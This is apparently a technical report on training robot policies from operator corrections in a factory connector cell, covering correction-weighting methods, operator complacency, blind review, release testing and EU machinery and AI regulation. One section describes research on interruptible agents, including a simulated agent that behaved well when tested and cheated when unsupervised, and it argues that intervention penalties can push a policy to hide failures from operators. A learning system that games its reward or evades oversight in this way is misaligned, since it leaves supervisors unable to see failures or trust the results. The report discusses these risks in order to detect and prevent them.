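| Hanging a snack packet | 0% | 21.7% | 85% |
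| Aligning a cloth | 36.7% | 73.3% | 90% |
| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3% | 76.7% | 90% |

While learning to hang the packet, BEE needed human control for 17% of the steps, compared with 62% for RLT. With a single tolerance per state instead of one per dimension, BEE did equally well with the charger but much worse with the packet. Imitating the corrections with DAgger lowered success with the charger from 90% to 63%. SiLRI and HIL-SERL failed completely on both tasks on which Zhao and colleagues tried them, but they had to train a policy from scratch on only a few dozen attempts, so their failure is weak evidence of how well they handle corrections.

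SiLRI and BEE both treat consistency as a sign of quality. If an operator always makes the same needless correction, the corrections have a small spread, so both methods keep the policy close to that correction.

### Takeovers of mixed quality

*ROVE* assumes that even skilled operators perform badly for part of a takeover. It divides each takeover into an adaptation phase, in which the operator hesitates or adjusts to the robot's pose, and a recovery phase, which moves the task forward. Its critic then favors the better recoveries by giving returns above its current estimate a weight of 0.7 and returns below it a weight of 0.3. Suppose half of the recoveries from a certain jam take 20 steps and half take 60, with a reward of −1 per step. An ordinary critic would value the jammed state at −40, and ROVE's would value it at −32. Training then marks the 30% of actions with the largest estimated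 improvement as good examples and the rest as bad ones.

Over three rounds of corrections on a humanoid robot, success rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster. HG-DAgger, which copied every takeover, ended below the starting policy on both tasks and often hesitated. These rates come from only 20 trials for the whiteboard and 30 for the toaster. The run that put the penalty at the start of the takeover and reached 50% success also used the longer horizon of 50 steps. It should therefore be compared with the 65% success rate at that horizon, so the timing of the penalty accounts for a loss of 15 percentage points.

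ROVE favours the higher returns, while GAINS acts on the lower ones. Both can be right because their returns vary for different reasons. If some operators free a jammed connector faster than others, the policy can learn the faster way, so it makes sense to favour the higher returns. Acting on the lower returns is safer if a motion's return depends on who is watching, because the policy can't choose the better outcome.

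A plant needs to know whether any of this works when several people correct one policy, and the studies offer little evidence.

| Method | Real people who supplied the corrections or demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Compatibility filter | Several per task, with one person's data added to another's |
| I3L | Three, each with a separate training history |
| GAINS | Two in the video study, number not given for training |
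| SiLRI | One per task, except for two in the skill comparison, who trained separate policies |
| BEE | Number not given, but multiple operators named as a next step |
| ROVE | Number not given |

Only Gandhi and colleagues clearly trained one policy on data from different people, and they used imitation learning. None of the four reinforcement-learning methods has a published test with conflicting corrections from several operators in one buffer. A plant that adopts one of these methods should run that test itself.

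### When the dissenter is right

An operator who disagrees with all the others may know the process best. In the agreement test, B alone would have stopped ten attempts, and six of those parts failed. A result like that would occur by chance less than one time in 500. A's 18 false alarms are also worth checking, because the electrical test doesn't detect scrapes. If an inspector finds scraped contacts on 12 of those 18 parts, A was reacting to a real defect and the test was the wrong reference.

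An operator can also look inconsistent because the policy lacks information the operator has. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) points out that demonstrations can be consistent for the operator but not for a policy that doesn't receive the same cues. Suppose an operator normally pushes with 12 newtons, but with 8 after hearing a scrape. Without a microphone, the log contains two forces for what looks like the same state. SiLRI would then loosen its limit where the operator's knowledge is most useful. The engineer can test for this by adding a microphone and checking whether the spread in force shrinks once the model includes the sound.

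Averaging is reasonable when operators follow the same instruction and any value between their choices would also work. If two people set the force limit to 28 and 30 newtons, 29 will probably do. The median is a good choice for takeover times that differ by a few frames, since one very late reaction barely affects it.

A person should settle the disagreement when averaging the corrections would produce a bad action, as when one operator corrects to the left and another to the right, or when one operator gives a specific reason that the others don't. A person should also decide when a wrong answer could injure someone or let a dangerous defect through, and the more cautious judgement should stand until they do. If operators disagree because their shifts have different instructions, the manager who issued the instructions should resolve the conflict.

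An experienced assembler who doesn't know who pressed the button could judge the 30 disputed recordings in about an hour, at two minutes each. The assembler should see the recording with sound, the material lot, the test result and each operator's reason. The engineer keeps the correction at full weight in training if stepping in was right and removes it if it was needless. If both choices were acceptable, the case shouldn't count against the policy. When two methods seem equally good, the plant can try both, compare speed and defects, and write the better one into the work instruction.

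When the assembler can't tell from the recording, the engineer should keep the case out of training and ask the operators to point out the cue at the cell.

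## How the policy and its supervisors change each other

Even when operators agree with each other, the way they supervise a policy changes as it learns from them. As the policy improves, they see fewer and different failures and begin to trust it. Their corrections change as a result, which changes the next policy trained on them. Fewer interventions per shift can be mistaken for progress, because the count may fall whether the policy is improving or operators are missing more failures.

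### Fewer interventions, more missed failures

Suppose the connector cell's policy fails 100 times in an early shift of 1,000 attempts, and operators catch 90% of the failures. Some months later it fails 60 times a shift and they catch half. For simplicity, assume that every intervention responds to a real failure.

| | Early shift | Later shift |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 60 |
| Share that operators catch | 90% | 50% |
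| Interventions | 90 | 30 |
| Missed failures | 10 | 30 |
| Missed failures as a share of uncorrected attempts | 1.1% | 3.1% |

Interventions fall by two thirds, and missed failures triple. The policy improves, with 40 fewer failures per shift, but operators miss 20 more failures per shift than before.

Training makes this worse if it treats an operator's silence as approval, as Expert Intervention Learning does. Such a pipeline labels 10% of failures as acceptable work in the early shift and half of them in the later shift. Training removes the failures that operators always catch, but it keeps the ones they rarely catch or makes them more common, because most of those are labeled good.

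The catch rate can therefore drop even if operators are just as attentive as before. Suppose 80 of the first 100 failures were loud jams, which operators always catch, and 20 were half-seated connectors, which they catch half the time, so they caught 90 in total. If training then removes every jam while half-seated connectors rise to 60, operators catch 30 of them, as in the table. The same numbers could also arise if the mix of failures stayed the same and operators became less attentive. The engineer can distinguish these explanations by sorting missed failures by type. If operators still catch nearly every jam, the cell needs a better way to detect half-seated connectors. If they now miss jams too, the plant has to change how people supervise.

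A falling takeover rate is a warning sign when the test failure rate among uncorrected attempts is rising. The electrical test doesn't detect every kind of failure, though, so a policy that scrapes more contacts would go unnoticed.

### How attention fades

*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes a common pattern in which people grow less aware of the situation, and less likely to take over when they need to, as automation becomes more robust. Automation complacency means monitoring a system too little because it usually works. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found it in both novices and experts when other tasks compete for their attention, and reports that simple practice doesn't cure it. An operator who watches four cells faces such competing demands. Making the machine less reliable doesn't cure complacency either. *Automation-Induced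 Complacency Potential* cites research in which people detected more failures when automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they worked manually.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, measured the effect in a simulated control task. Fifty-six engineering students supervised a space capsule's life-support system, diagnosed its faults and ordered repairs. Fourteen worked unaided. The other 42 had an aid that named each fault and, for some students, also recommended or carried out the response. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly over two hours and then got one wrong. The researchers had told everyone to check its diagnoses, but 18 of the 42 students accepted the wrong one. Thirteen of the 14 unaided students identified the same fault correctly.

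Eleven of those 18 students had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. But the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis spent no longer on each reading than they did for routine faults, while those who noticed the error slowed down. So a log entry showing that an operator opened the right camera view doesn't prove that the operator took in what was on it.

The aid was still worth having, since aided students diagnosed about 98% of the faults correctly during those two hours, even counting the wrong diagnosis, compared with 91% for the unaided group. But their remaining errors were concentrated in cases where the automation had failed, which are the cases a plant keeps a supervisor to handle.

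Students also skipped more checks when the checks were laborious. They completed 98% of the necessary checks for simple faults but 91% for the most complex ones, which required them to operate the system to confirm the diagnosis. In the connector cell, an operator is more likely to test a latch if it takes one button press than if it requires opening the guard.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, studied a situation closer to that of a policy and its supervisor. They had 47 chemical engineering students run a simulated formaldehyde plant, and about half received suggestions that included control settings from a reinforcement-learning policy. These students recovered from faults faster and reported less workload, but they scored lower on questionnaires about their awareness of the situation. Within this group,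 though, students who acknowledged more suggestions scored higher on one of the questionnaires, so the evidence on awareness is mixed. The consequences for the plant were nearly the same in both groups.

The best evidence from a real factory suggests that supervisors can also trust a machine too little. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), 48 workers at a Siemens plant each judged 200 images of circuit boards with help from an AI quality score. Workers who saw only the score found 82.0% of the defects, although the AI alone would have found 92.9%. A worker who accepted every score would have matched the AI, so blind trust can't explain the gap. These workers overruled about 6.5% of the AI's correct judgements and accepted 13.6% of its wrong ones. Workers who also saw a heatmap of the suspicious area found 93.0%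 of the defects and accepted only 3.1% of the wrong judgements. Nobody worked without the AI, so the experiment can't show whether using it made anyone less attentive. The results do suggest that the connector cell should show operators why it classifies a connector as seated.

The engineer can check for fading attention in the cell's own log by measuring how long operators wait to take over after the sideways force passes 15 newtons. If the median delay for the same kind of jam grows from one policy version to the next, operators are probably watching less closely.

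### Less practice, worse takeovers

If takeovers fall from 90 to 30 per shift, at two seconds each, the time operators spend steering the robot falls from three minutes to one, and several people may share that minute. When a difficult jam comes, the person who takes over is out of practice, and their clumsy rescue goes into the replay buffer.

The experimental evidence for this loss of skill is weaker than the evidence on attention. At the end of the life-support experiment, Manzey and colleagues took the aids away. Compared with the start, students whose aid had only given diagnoses or advice kept the oxygen level in range better, while those whose aid had carried out the repairs did slightly worse. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but the researchers call the signs of skill loss weak. The students had also used the aids for only two hours, so the experiment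 can't show what happens after a year.

If operators take longer to clear similar jams from one policy version to the next, or if more of their takeovers end with a damaged part, they need practice. Ten manual insertions at the start of a shift provide it in a couple of minutes and also supply new demonstrations.

### What a penalty on interventions rewards

As operators become less attentive, they unintentionally intervene less often. A method that penalises interventions, such as RLIF, makes reducing them the goal of training. The penalty removes a property that some learning rules otherwise have.

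In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied how to stop human interruptions from distorting what a robot learns. In their example, a robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which matters more. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down and carry it indoors, so it gets 0. If the robot counts the shutdowns as part of the task, trips outside average about 0.5, so it learns to stay in and sort. A safely interruptible algorithm still learns the policy that would be best if nobody interrupted it again.

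Whether it does depends on how it values the next step. Q-learning, a standard off-policy method, moves its estimate for an action towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

which uses the best action available in the next state, whatever the robot actually did there. If a person forces the robot to stop, Q-learning records the result under "stop", and its estimate for carrying a box doesn't change. Sarsa, a standard on-policy method, moves towards

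$$r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{executed}}),$$

which uses the action that actually followed. If half of those actions are forced stops, going outside looks less valuable. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't. They also repaired Sarsa by drawing the next action from the robot's own policy instead of using the executed one.

The proofs assume that the task reward is correct and that the robot keeps trying every action in every state, so people can't interrupt the same situation every time during learning. The connector cell, with its camera images and an operator who stops every jam, doesn't meet these conditions exactly. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can easily be made safe in this sense.

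Whether an algorithm ignores interruptions depends on whether its target includes their effect. Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that this doesn't match the division between off-policy and on-policy methods, since the repaired Sarsa ignores interruptions but is still on-policy. HIL-SERL's critic takes the next action from the current policy, as the repaired Sarsa does, so in principle it ignores takeovers too. But if an engineer trains the critic on the sum of rewards over the next dozen steps, those steps include whatever the operator did, so the target includes part of the takeover's effect.

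Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning also takes interruptions into account if it receives the policy's original action instead of the one executed. If a robot cell logs "push" when the operator stopped the robot, the critic learns that pushing leads to a standstill.

In one of Langlois and Everitt's simulations, a supervisor first tests the policy on a simulated task and aborts the real task if the policy cheats in the test. The reward is 2 for honest work on the real task, 3 for successful cheating and −3 for an abort. Q-learning cheated on both tasks, and the supervisor stopped it every time. Sarsa moved to the simulated task, where nobody supervised it, and cheated there for a reward of 1. An evolutionary method, which keeps whatever earns the most, learned to behave well in the test and cheat on the real task. It earned 3 and looked faultless to the supervisor. Langlois and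 Everitt consider Q-learning arguably preferable despite its low score, because it leaves the flaw in the reward visible.

Deliberately penalising interventions removes this protection. Q-learning ignores forced changes to its actions, but it still maximises whatever reward it receives. If the reward is −1 before each intervention, training favours anything that prevents interventions, including failures that the operator can't see as well as good insertions. The policy needs no notion of a supervisor for this, because training reinforces the motions that draw fewer penalties.

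Suppose one policy seats 90% of connectors and jams the other 10%, and operators take over after every jam. If the only reward is a penalty of −1 per takeover, with no discounting, this policy averages −0.1 per attempt. A second policy leaves every connector half-seated, but the gripper hides the latch, so operators notice and take over only 5% of the time. It averages −0.05, so training favours the second policy.

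A reward of 10 for each seated connector changes the comparison. The first policy then averages 8.9, while the second averages 4.95 if the success classifier wrongly accepts half of the half-seated connectors. The second policy scores higher only if the classifier accepts more than 89.5% of them. Without any penalty, that threshold would be 90%, so a small penalty beside a large success reward adds almost no incentive to hide failures. The main danger is a classifier that fails in the same situations as the operator, which is likely if both rely on a view that the gripper can block. Independent inspection removes most of the remaining incentive to hide failures, because a half-seated connector that fails the electrical test earns nothing once the test has corrected the rewards in the buffer, regardless of where the gripper was.

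The experiments behind this argument used small simulated worlds, so they show that the incentive exists but not how often it matters on a real line. An engineer can check for the problem by comparing where the gripper ends up in each policy version. If the gripper blocks the view of the latch more often in a newer version, and missed failures cluster in those attempts, training has probably pushed the policy toward positions where failures go unseen.

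### Labels that repeat the old mistakes

A quick way to label thousands of images is to have the current classifier suggest a label for each and ask an operator to confirm it. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* notes that complacency may also affect this kind of assisted annotation. If it does, operators will confirm some of the classifier's mistakes, which then enter the training data.

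If operators see only the classifier's score and do as well as the Siemens workers studied by Senoner and colleagues, they will accept 14 of every 100 half-seated connectors that it calls seated. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists looking for lung lesions accepted 42% of the AI's wrong judgements, and 49% when they also saw a heatmap. A latch behind a gripper may be more like a faint lesion than like a missing component on a circuit board, so the true number could be closer to 42 than to 14. If operators check only the images on which the classifier is unsure, they will miss all its confident mistakes.

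Mistaken labels of this kind all reinforce the error the classifier already makes. The next classifier is more confident that half-seated connectors are seated, the policy produces more of them, and operators see more of them labeled "seated" on the screen. EvoHIL breaks only part of this loop, because it treats the operator's confirmations as correct. The EU's AI Act requires developers to address such feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning.

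To measure how much the classifier's verdict influences operators, the engineer can have them label the same 200 images twice, a few weeks apart, once with the verdict visible and once without. If they agree with the classifier on 99% of the images when they see its verdict and on 93% when they don't, the verdict is shaping their labels. New training labels should then come from people who can't see it.

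### Operators adapt to the machine and to targets

Operators also change the work to suit the robot. An operator who notices that it jams on housings lying at an angle may start straightening them in the tray. Takeovers then fall, which looks like an improvement in the policy in the log, but the jams return when that operator goes on holiday. The engineer can detect this by checking whether the takeover rate depends on who loads the trays. Straightening the housings may be a good way to run the cell, but the engineer has to know about it before comparing policy versions.

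Targets can have a larger effect. If a manager asks for no more than 30 takeovers per shift while the policy still fails 60 times, operators can meet the target by leaving the other 30 failures uncorrected. The figures then match those for the later shift in the table, although the policy's blind spots and the operators' attention have not changed. If the training team instead praises shifts that supply many corrections, operators have a reason to take over when nothing is wrong.

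Direct measures of attention invite similar behaviour. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recounts that, after the first investigation of a death caused by a self-driving car, the US National Transportation Safety Board named automation complacency as a major factor and recommended that manufacturers monitor drivers' attentiveness. But some systems in partly automated cars check only for force on the steering wheel, and *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* notes that drivers can defeat them by placing objects on the wheel. Similarly, an operator who has to press a button every five minutes to show that they are paying attention can do so without looking at the robot.

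An engineer can recognise a target's effect by a change in the takeover rate on the day the target starts, while the policy version stays the same. Takeover counts that cluster just below the limit are another sign.

### Reviewing attempts that nobody corrected

The most useful countermeasure is to look at a random sample of the attempts in which nobody intervened. To estimate a rate *p* to within a margin *d* with 95% confidence, the engineer needs about

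$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

reviews. For a missed-failure rate of 3% and a margin of one percentage point, *n* is about 1,120. The later shift has 970 uncorrected attempts, so reviewing 112 per shift reaches that number in ten shifts:

1. When an attempt ends without an intervention, the cell selects it for review with a probability of 11.5%. Nobody chooses the interesting ones.
2. The cell hides the policy version, the operator code, the classifier's verdict and the test result.
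3. The engineer mixes in about ten recordings of known failures, so that the reviewer can't assume that every attempt went well.
4. Someone who didn't supervise that shift marks each attempt as a success or a failure. At 10 seconds each, this takes about 20 minutes.
5. An inspector checks the parts from attempts that the reviewer marked as failures, and the pipeline corrects the rewards of confirmed failures in the replay buffer.

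One shift isn't enough to judge a trend. Its 112 reviews would contain about three failures if the failure rate were 3% and about one if it were 1%, and chance could produce that difference.

Reviewers make mistakes as well. *DualFusionNet* cites figures from textile inspection according to which people miss 25% to 40% of defects and stay focused for only 10 to 30 minutes. The known failures in the sample show how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches 70% of failures and wrongly marks 1% of good attempts, a true rate of 3% produces marks on

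$$0.03\times 0.70 + 0.97\times 0.01 = 3.07\%$$

of the recordings. This looks right only because the two kinds of error happen to cancel out. At a true rate of 1%, the same reviewer would mark 1.69%. Subtracting the 1% of false marks and dividing by 0.69, the difference between the two detection rates, gives the true rate in both cases. The correction also widens the margin from 1 point to about 1.5, and restoring it would take about 2,400 reviews.

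A latch can be half-seated where no camera can see it, so an inspector has to pull on the connectors from some of the selected attempts, including ones that the reviewer passed based on the recording.

The review lets the plant estimate how many failures operators miss, which the takeover log doesn't show. With 30 real failures caught per shift and a missed-failure rate of 3.1%, plus or minus one percentage point, operators miss another 20 to 40, so they catch between 43% and 60% of failures. That would alarm a manager who had only seen takeovers fall by two thirds. In training, only attempts that passed a review or a test should count as approved.

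### Seeded faults, rotation and staff appraisal

A seeded fault is a failure that the engineer causes on purpose, for example by putting a housing with a blocked latch into the tray. The engineer uses seeded faults to measure whether operators notice a failure while it happens and how long they take. Three per shift gives 60 after 20 shifts, enough to estimate a catch rate of 50% to within about 13 percentage points. Operators should know that the plant seeds faults, but not when. The cell must remove the spoiled parts automatically and keep these attempts out of training, since the policy did not cause the failures.

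Seeding can also make people more alert. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey) found that experiencing a failure had a stronger effect than experiencing reliable operation. But the benefit may be narrow. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey), some of the 24 participants experienced missed alarms during training, while the others were only told that failures could occur. Those who had experienced missed alarms overlooked fewer faults when the alarm stayed silent, but they accepted wrong diagnoses as often as the others. The connector cell should therefore seed both failures that raise no alarm and failures that the screen wrongly reports as "seated".

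People can't sustain close attention for hours, according to research summarised in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, so supervisors should rotate. Swapping them every 20 to 30 minutes is a reasonable starting point, and the seeded faults can be used to test whether it helps. The person on watch shouldn't have other work, because competing tasks bring on complacency. Rotating people between cells also makes it easier to notice when a supervisor has been quietly compensating for a robot's weakness.

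These measures won't work if operators expect the data to count against them. An operator who fears a bad appraisal for missing a seeded fault will take over whenever a movement looks doubtful, and one whose bonus depends on few takeovers will let failures pass. The plant should store the corrections, review results and seeded-fault scores under operator codes, and keep the list that links codes to names away from line managers. It should not set individual targets for any of these numbers. If an operator's results suggest they need practice, a trainer can raise it with them without putting it in their personnel file.

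## Testing an updated policy and releasing it to the line

Suppose version 14 of the policy runs the connector cell, and the engineer has trained version 15 on another month of sorted corrections. The training results look better, but they can't justify a switch because operators helped in many of those attempts and the same success classifier both issued the rewards and scored the outcomes. The plant needs a separate test that starts without risking any parts and gives the new policy more control at each stage.

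| Step | What to measure | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze version 15 | Whether the installed copy gives the same actions as the trained one on 1,000 stored steps | Any difference |
| Replay logged cases | How often it repeats a motion that led to damage | More repeats than version 14, or any motion larger than the cell allows |
| Run it in shadow | Late actions and oversized motions on live data | More than 10 late actions per shift, or any oversized motion |
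| Give it limited authority | Good parts made without help, out of all attempts started | The 12th failure within 300 attempts, or any safety stop that the policy caused |
| Compare it with version 14 on the same lots | Parts that fail the electrical test | Version 15 causes more than two thirds of the first 45 failures |
| Release it | Test failures per hour | Six failures among the parts from one hour |

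### From freezing to limited authority

To freeze a policy, the engineer stops its training and locks everything it depends on, including the camera cropping and the software that turns its outputs into motion. HIL-SERL regularly sends an updated policy to the robot, so a test run during training covers many slightly different policies. After the freeze, the cell keeps logging corrections, but they are used to train the next policy, version 16.

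In the replay, the engineer feeds recorded sensor data to the new policy and compares its proposals with what happened. At step 60 of attempt 412, for example, version 15 shouldn't propose to keep pushing. The cases must come from days and lots that the engineer kept out of training, because the policy may have memorised the others. Replay can test only single decisions. If version 15 would have levelled the connector at step 50, the recorded image at step 51 still shows the result of version 14's push. The engineer can't rely on the critic to judge what would have followed, because training has already selected the actions it rates highly, including any it overrates.

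During the shadow run, version 15 computes actions from live data while version 14 moves the robot. This exposes faults such as a camera delay or an action that takes longer than a tenth of a second to compute. An experienced assembler can also review the largest disagreements between the versions. But version 14's actions still determine which situations arise, so the shadow run doesn't test whether version 15 can recover from its own mistakes. The plant in Yokkaichi came closer to a real test because operators carried out the recommendations they accepted, but nobody could do that at ten decisions a second.

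Version 15 then controls the robot for 300 attempts, at half speed and with a force limit of 20 newtons instead of 30. An operator watches only this cell, and an inspector checks every part. If version 14 fails in 2% of attempts, an equally good policy would fail about 6 times in 300. It would have only about a 2% chance of reaching the limit of 12 failures, while a policy that fails in 6% of attempts would have about a 94% chance. The engineer then has to raise speed and force in steps and repeat the check, since a policy that works at half speed may fail at full speed.

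### Assisted runs are not successes

Suppose that in 1,000 attempts the policy seats 900 connectors alone, an operator helps to seat 80, and 20 fail. Counting the assisted attempts as successes gives a success rate of 98%. Excluding them gives 900 out of 920, or 97.8%, which is almost as misleading because it leaves out the policy's hardest cases. The policy completed 90% of the attempts without help.

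This figure is too low if some of the takeovers were unnecessary. During the test, operators should therefore step in only to prevent damage or injury and let harmless failures run to the end. A takeover caused by a missing tray can be left out of the count, but someone who doesn't know which policy version was running should confirm the reason.

The intervention rate can't replace this measure, because takeovers can fall by two thirds while missed failures triple, and because the rate also depends on who is watching. It can still show roughly how much work the policy causes if the same operators supervise both versions without knowing which is running. To judge quality, the plant needs part tests and blind review of uncorrected attempts.

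### How many trials are enough

If a policy fails with probability *p*, it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The upper 95% confidence limit is the failure rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If a policy succeeds in all 100 of 100 trials, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 2.95%. That is good enough for a laboratory paper to distinguish a method that always succeeds from one that succeeds half the time. On a line making 1,000 parts a shift, however, the same result is compatible with almost 30 failures per shift. Luo, Sushkov and colleagues' 99.8% success rate over 13,096 connector insertions is more useful to a plant than a perfect score over 100, because it puts the true failure rate between roughly 0.1% and 0.3%.

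It takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or three shifts, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts fail. Even a good policy may not pass this test. The last column of the table assumes a policy with a true failure rate of 1 in 5,000.

| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that this policy passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 75% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 87% |
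| 5 | 10,500 | 98% |

The engineer has to choose a row of the table before the test starts. If the plant plans 3,000 trials but extends the test to 4,750 whenever it sees one failure, a policy with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. Further extensions raise that chance again.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, but parts from one lot resemble each other. Suppose one lot in 20 has tight housings that version 15 can't handle. If all 3,000 trials use three lots, there is an 86% chance that none of them is tight, and the policy passes with a perfect score. The test needs parts from 59 lots to have a 95% chance of including at least one tight lot. Setting aside 50 housings from every delivery would build up this supply of parts without slowing the line.

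### Comparing both versions on the same lots

If version 14 runs in May and version 15 in June, a new material lot or a change of gripper pads can be mistaken for an effect of the policy. Interleaving the versions avoids this. In a lot of 250 housings, for example, each version handles 125, and a coin toss decides which goes first.

If version 14 fails the electrical test on 2% of parts and version 15 on 1%, the plant needs about 2,300 parts per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That takes 19 lots, or just under five shifts, if each lot is split between the versions. If whole lots go to one version or the other, and the failure rate varies between lots with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the comparison takes about 50 lots. Detecting a smaller improvement, from 2% to 1.5%, takes about 22 shifts even with split lots.

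If the two policies were equally good, version 15 would cause more than two thirds of the first 45 failures only about one time in a hundred, so a share that high is a reasonable point to end the comparison early. If the new version is faster but causes more defects, whether it goes ahead depends on the cost per defect that the quality manager has set.

### A way back that somebody has tried

Before the release, a technician should switch the running cell back to version 14, time the switch, and make 50 parts. The switch has to restore everything frozen with version 14. It must happen between attempts so that the policy doesn't change while a connector is halfway into its housing. About 125 untested parts will be on their way to the test station when the switch happens, and the plant needs somewhere to hold them.

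If version 15 of the policy fails on 1% of parts, an alarm set to go off at six or more failures among an hour's parts would do so by chance about once in 70 shifts. If the failure rate jumps to 10%, the alarm would go off within the first full hour of test results about 98% of the time. A slow rise would not trigger it that quickly, so the plant also needs a cumulative sum chart.

The old version can also become outdated. After half a year of new fixtures and housings, version 14 may perform worse than the version it is supposed to replace in an emergency. The plant can check this by running one lot a month with version 14. If it no longer works, the plant needs another fallback, such as manual assembly.

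### Limits outside the reward

Training maximises expected return, so other parts of the reward can outweigh a penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99, seating a connector five steps sooner raises a return of 0.60 by about 0.03. If the faster motion breaks the force limit in one attempt in a hundred and the penalty is 2, the average penalty is only 0.02. Training therefore produces the faster motion, and the cell breaks the limit ten times a shift. A larger penalty would reverse this result, but penalties apply only during training and can't stop the arm once the engineer has frozen the policy.

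Limits on force, speed and temperature that protect people therefore belong in separate safety functions, which keep working whatever the policy does. In the connector cell, a safety controller can monitor the arm's speed and cut the drive power if the arm moves too fast. This works whether the arm is controlled by version 14, version 15 or an operator with a 3D mouse. The plant doesn't have to revalidate the safety function for every policy update, provided that the new policy doesn't create a hazard that the risk assessment left out.

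The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) has revised ISO 10218, the reference standard for industrial robots, for the first time since 2011. Part 1 covers the robot itself. One clause addresses safety functions, including their performance, fault detection and parameter settings, and others address speed monitoring, software limits on motion, and limits on power and force. Part 2 covers the complete cell, from design and commissioning to operation and maintenance (ISO, 2025). The US version of the revised standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, also has a third part on the use of robot cells, according to ANSI.

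The new edition includes requirements for robots that share a workspace with people but no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" because, ISO explains, only an application can be verified as collaborative. A force-limited arm can still press a sharp pin into somebody's hand, so the plant has to assess the arm together with its gripper, connector and fixture. Hand-guided control has its own clause, which matters to a plant where operators correct the robot by pushing the arm.

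A limit that protects only the part, like the force limit in SHaRe-RL, can run in ordinary control software, but it should still work independently of the policy. Process temperatures need their own interlocks, like those that stayed active at Yokkaichi. The engineer should also count how often each limit stops the policy. If version 15 triggers the speed limit every few attempts, it isn't ready for release, even if every part is good.

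### The Machinery Regulation from January 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. A plant that builds a cell for its own use counts as a manufacturer under the new regulation.

The Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions", as well as machinery with such systems built in. A safety function is meant to eliminate or reduce a risk, and its failure could increase that risk. A learned camera model that slows the robot when somebody approaches performs a safety function, but the insertion policy doesn't as long as other devices protect people.

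The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a frozen policy counts. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that a trained model can count even if it no longer learns after deployment, because training makes its behaviour hard to predict. In *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), the law firm Gowling WLG likewise expects mandatory certification for any machinery that uses machine learning for safety functions. Neither view is binding, and Intertek has a commercial interest in the question, but a plant shouldn't rely on freezing a model to avoid the assessment.

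Some of the Regulation's requirements for control systems matter even if the policy performs no safety function:

- If the machine is self-evolving and designed for varying levels of autonomy, its control system must keep it within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. An operator's override may therefore lower the force limit that protects people, but must not be able to raise it beyond the safe value.
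- The risk assessment must cover hazards from any change in behaviour that the manufacturer intends and can foresee.
- The control system must be able to keep a log of interventions and uploaded versions of safety software for five years after the upload. Elsewhere the Regulation uses "intervention" for access to hardware or software, so the rule probably doesn't cover every takeover at the cell.

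The Regulation's ergonomic principles for manufacturers also include avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. A cell that needs someone to watch it for eight hours to stay safe fits poorly with that principle.

A policy update can count as a substantial modification if the manufacturer hadn't planned it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. An update that makes the robot insert connectors more gently doesn't meet this definition, but one that needs a larger workspace, and therefore new guards and changes to the safety controls, might. Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties, so the original manufacturer should describe the planned range of updates in its documentation.

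### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires that people can oversee these systems effectively, which includes understanding their limits, staying aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, overriding their output and stopping them. Under Article 15(4), developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A classifier that retrains on labels it suggested can create this feedback loop.

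AI in a product falls under the high-risk rules only if the product needs an outside assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI used only for automation, performance optimisation or quality control unrelated to safety no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The connector cell's policy and success classifier should therefore fall outside the definition. The exemption wouldn't apply if only the policy kept the arm from hitting somebody, so separate safety functions also help with the legal classification. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* that the European Commission has drafted guidelines on this classification.

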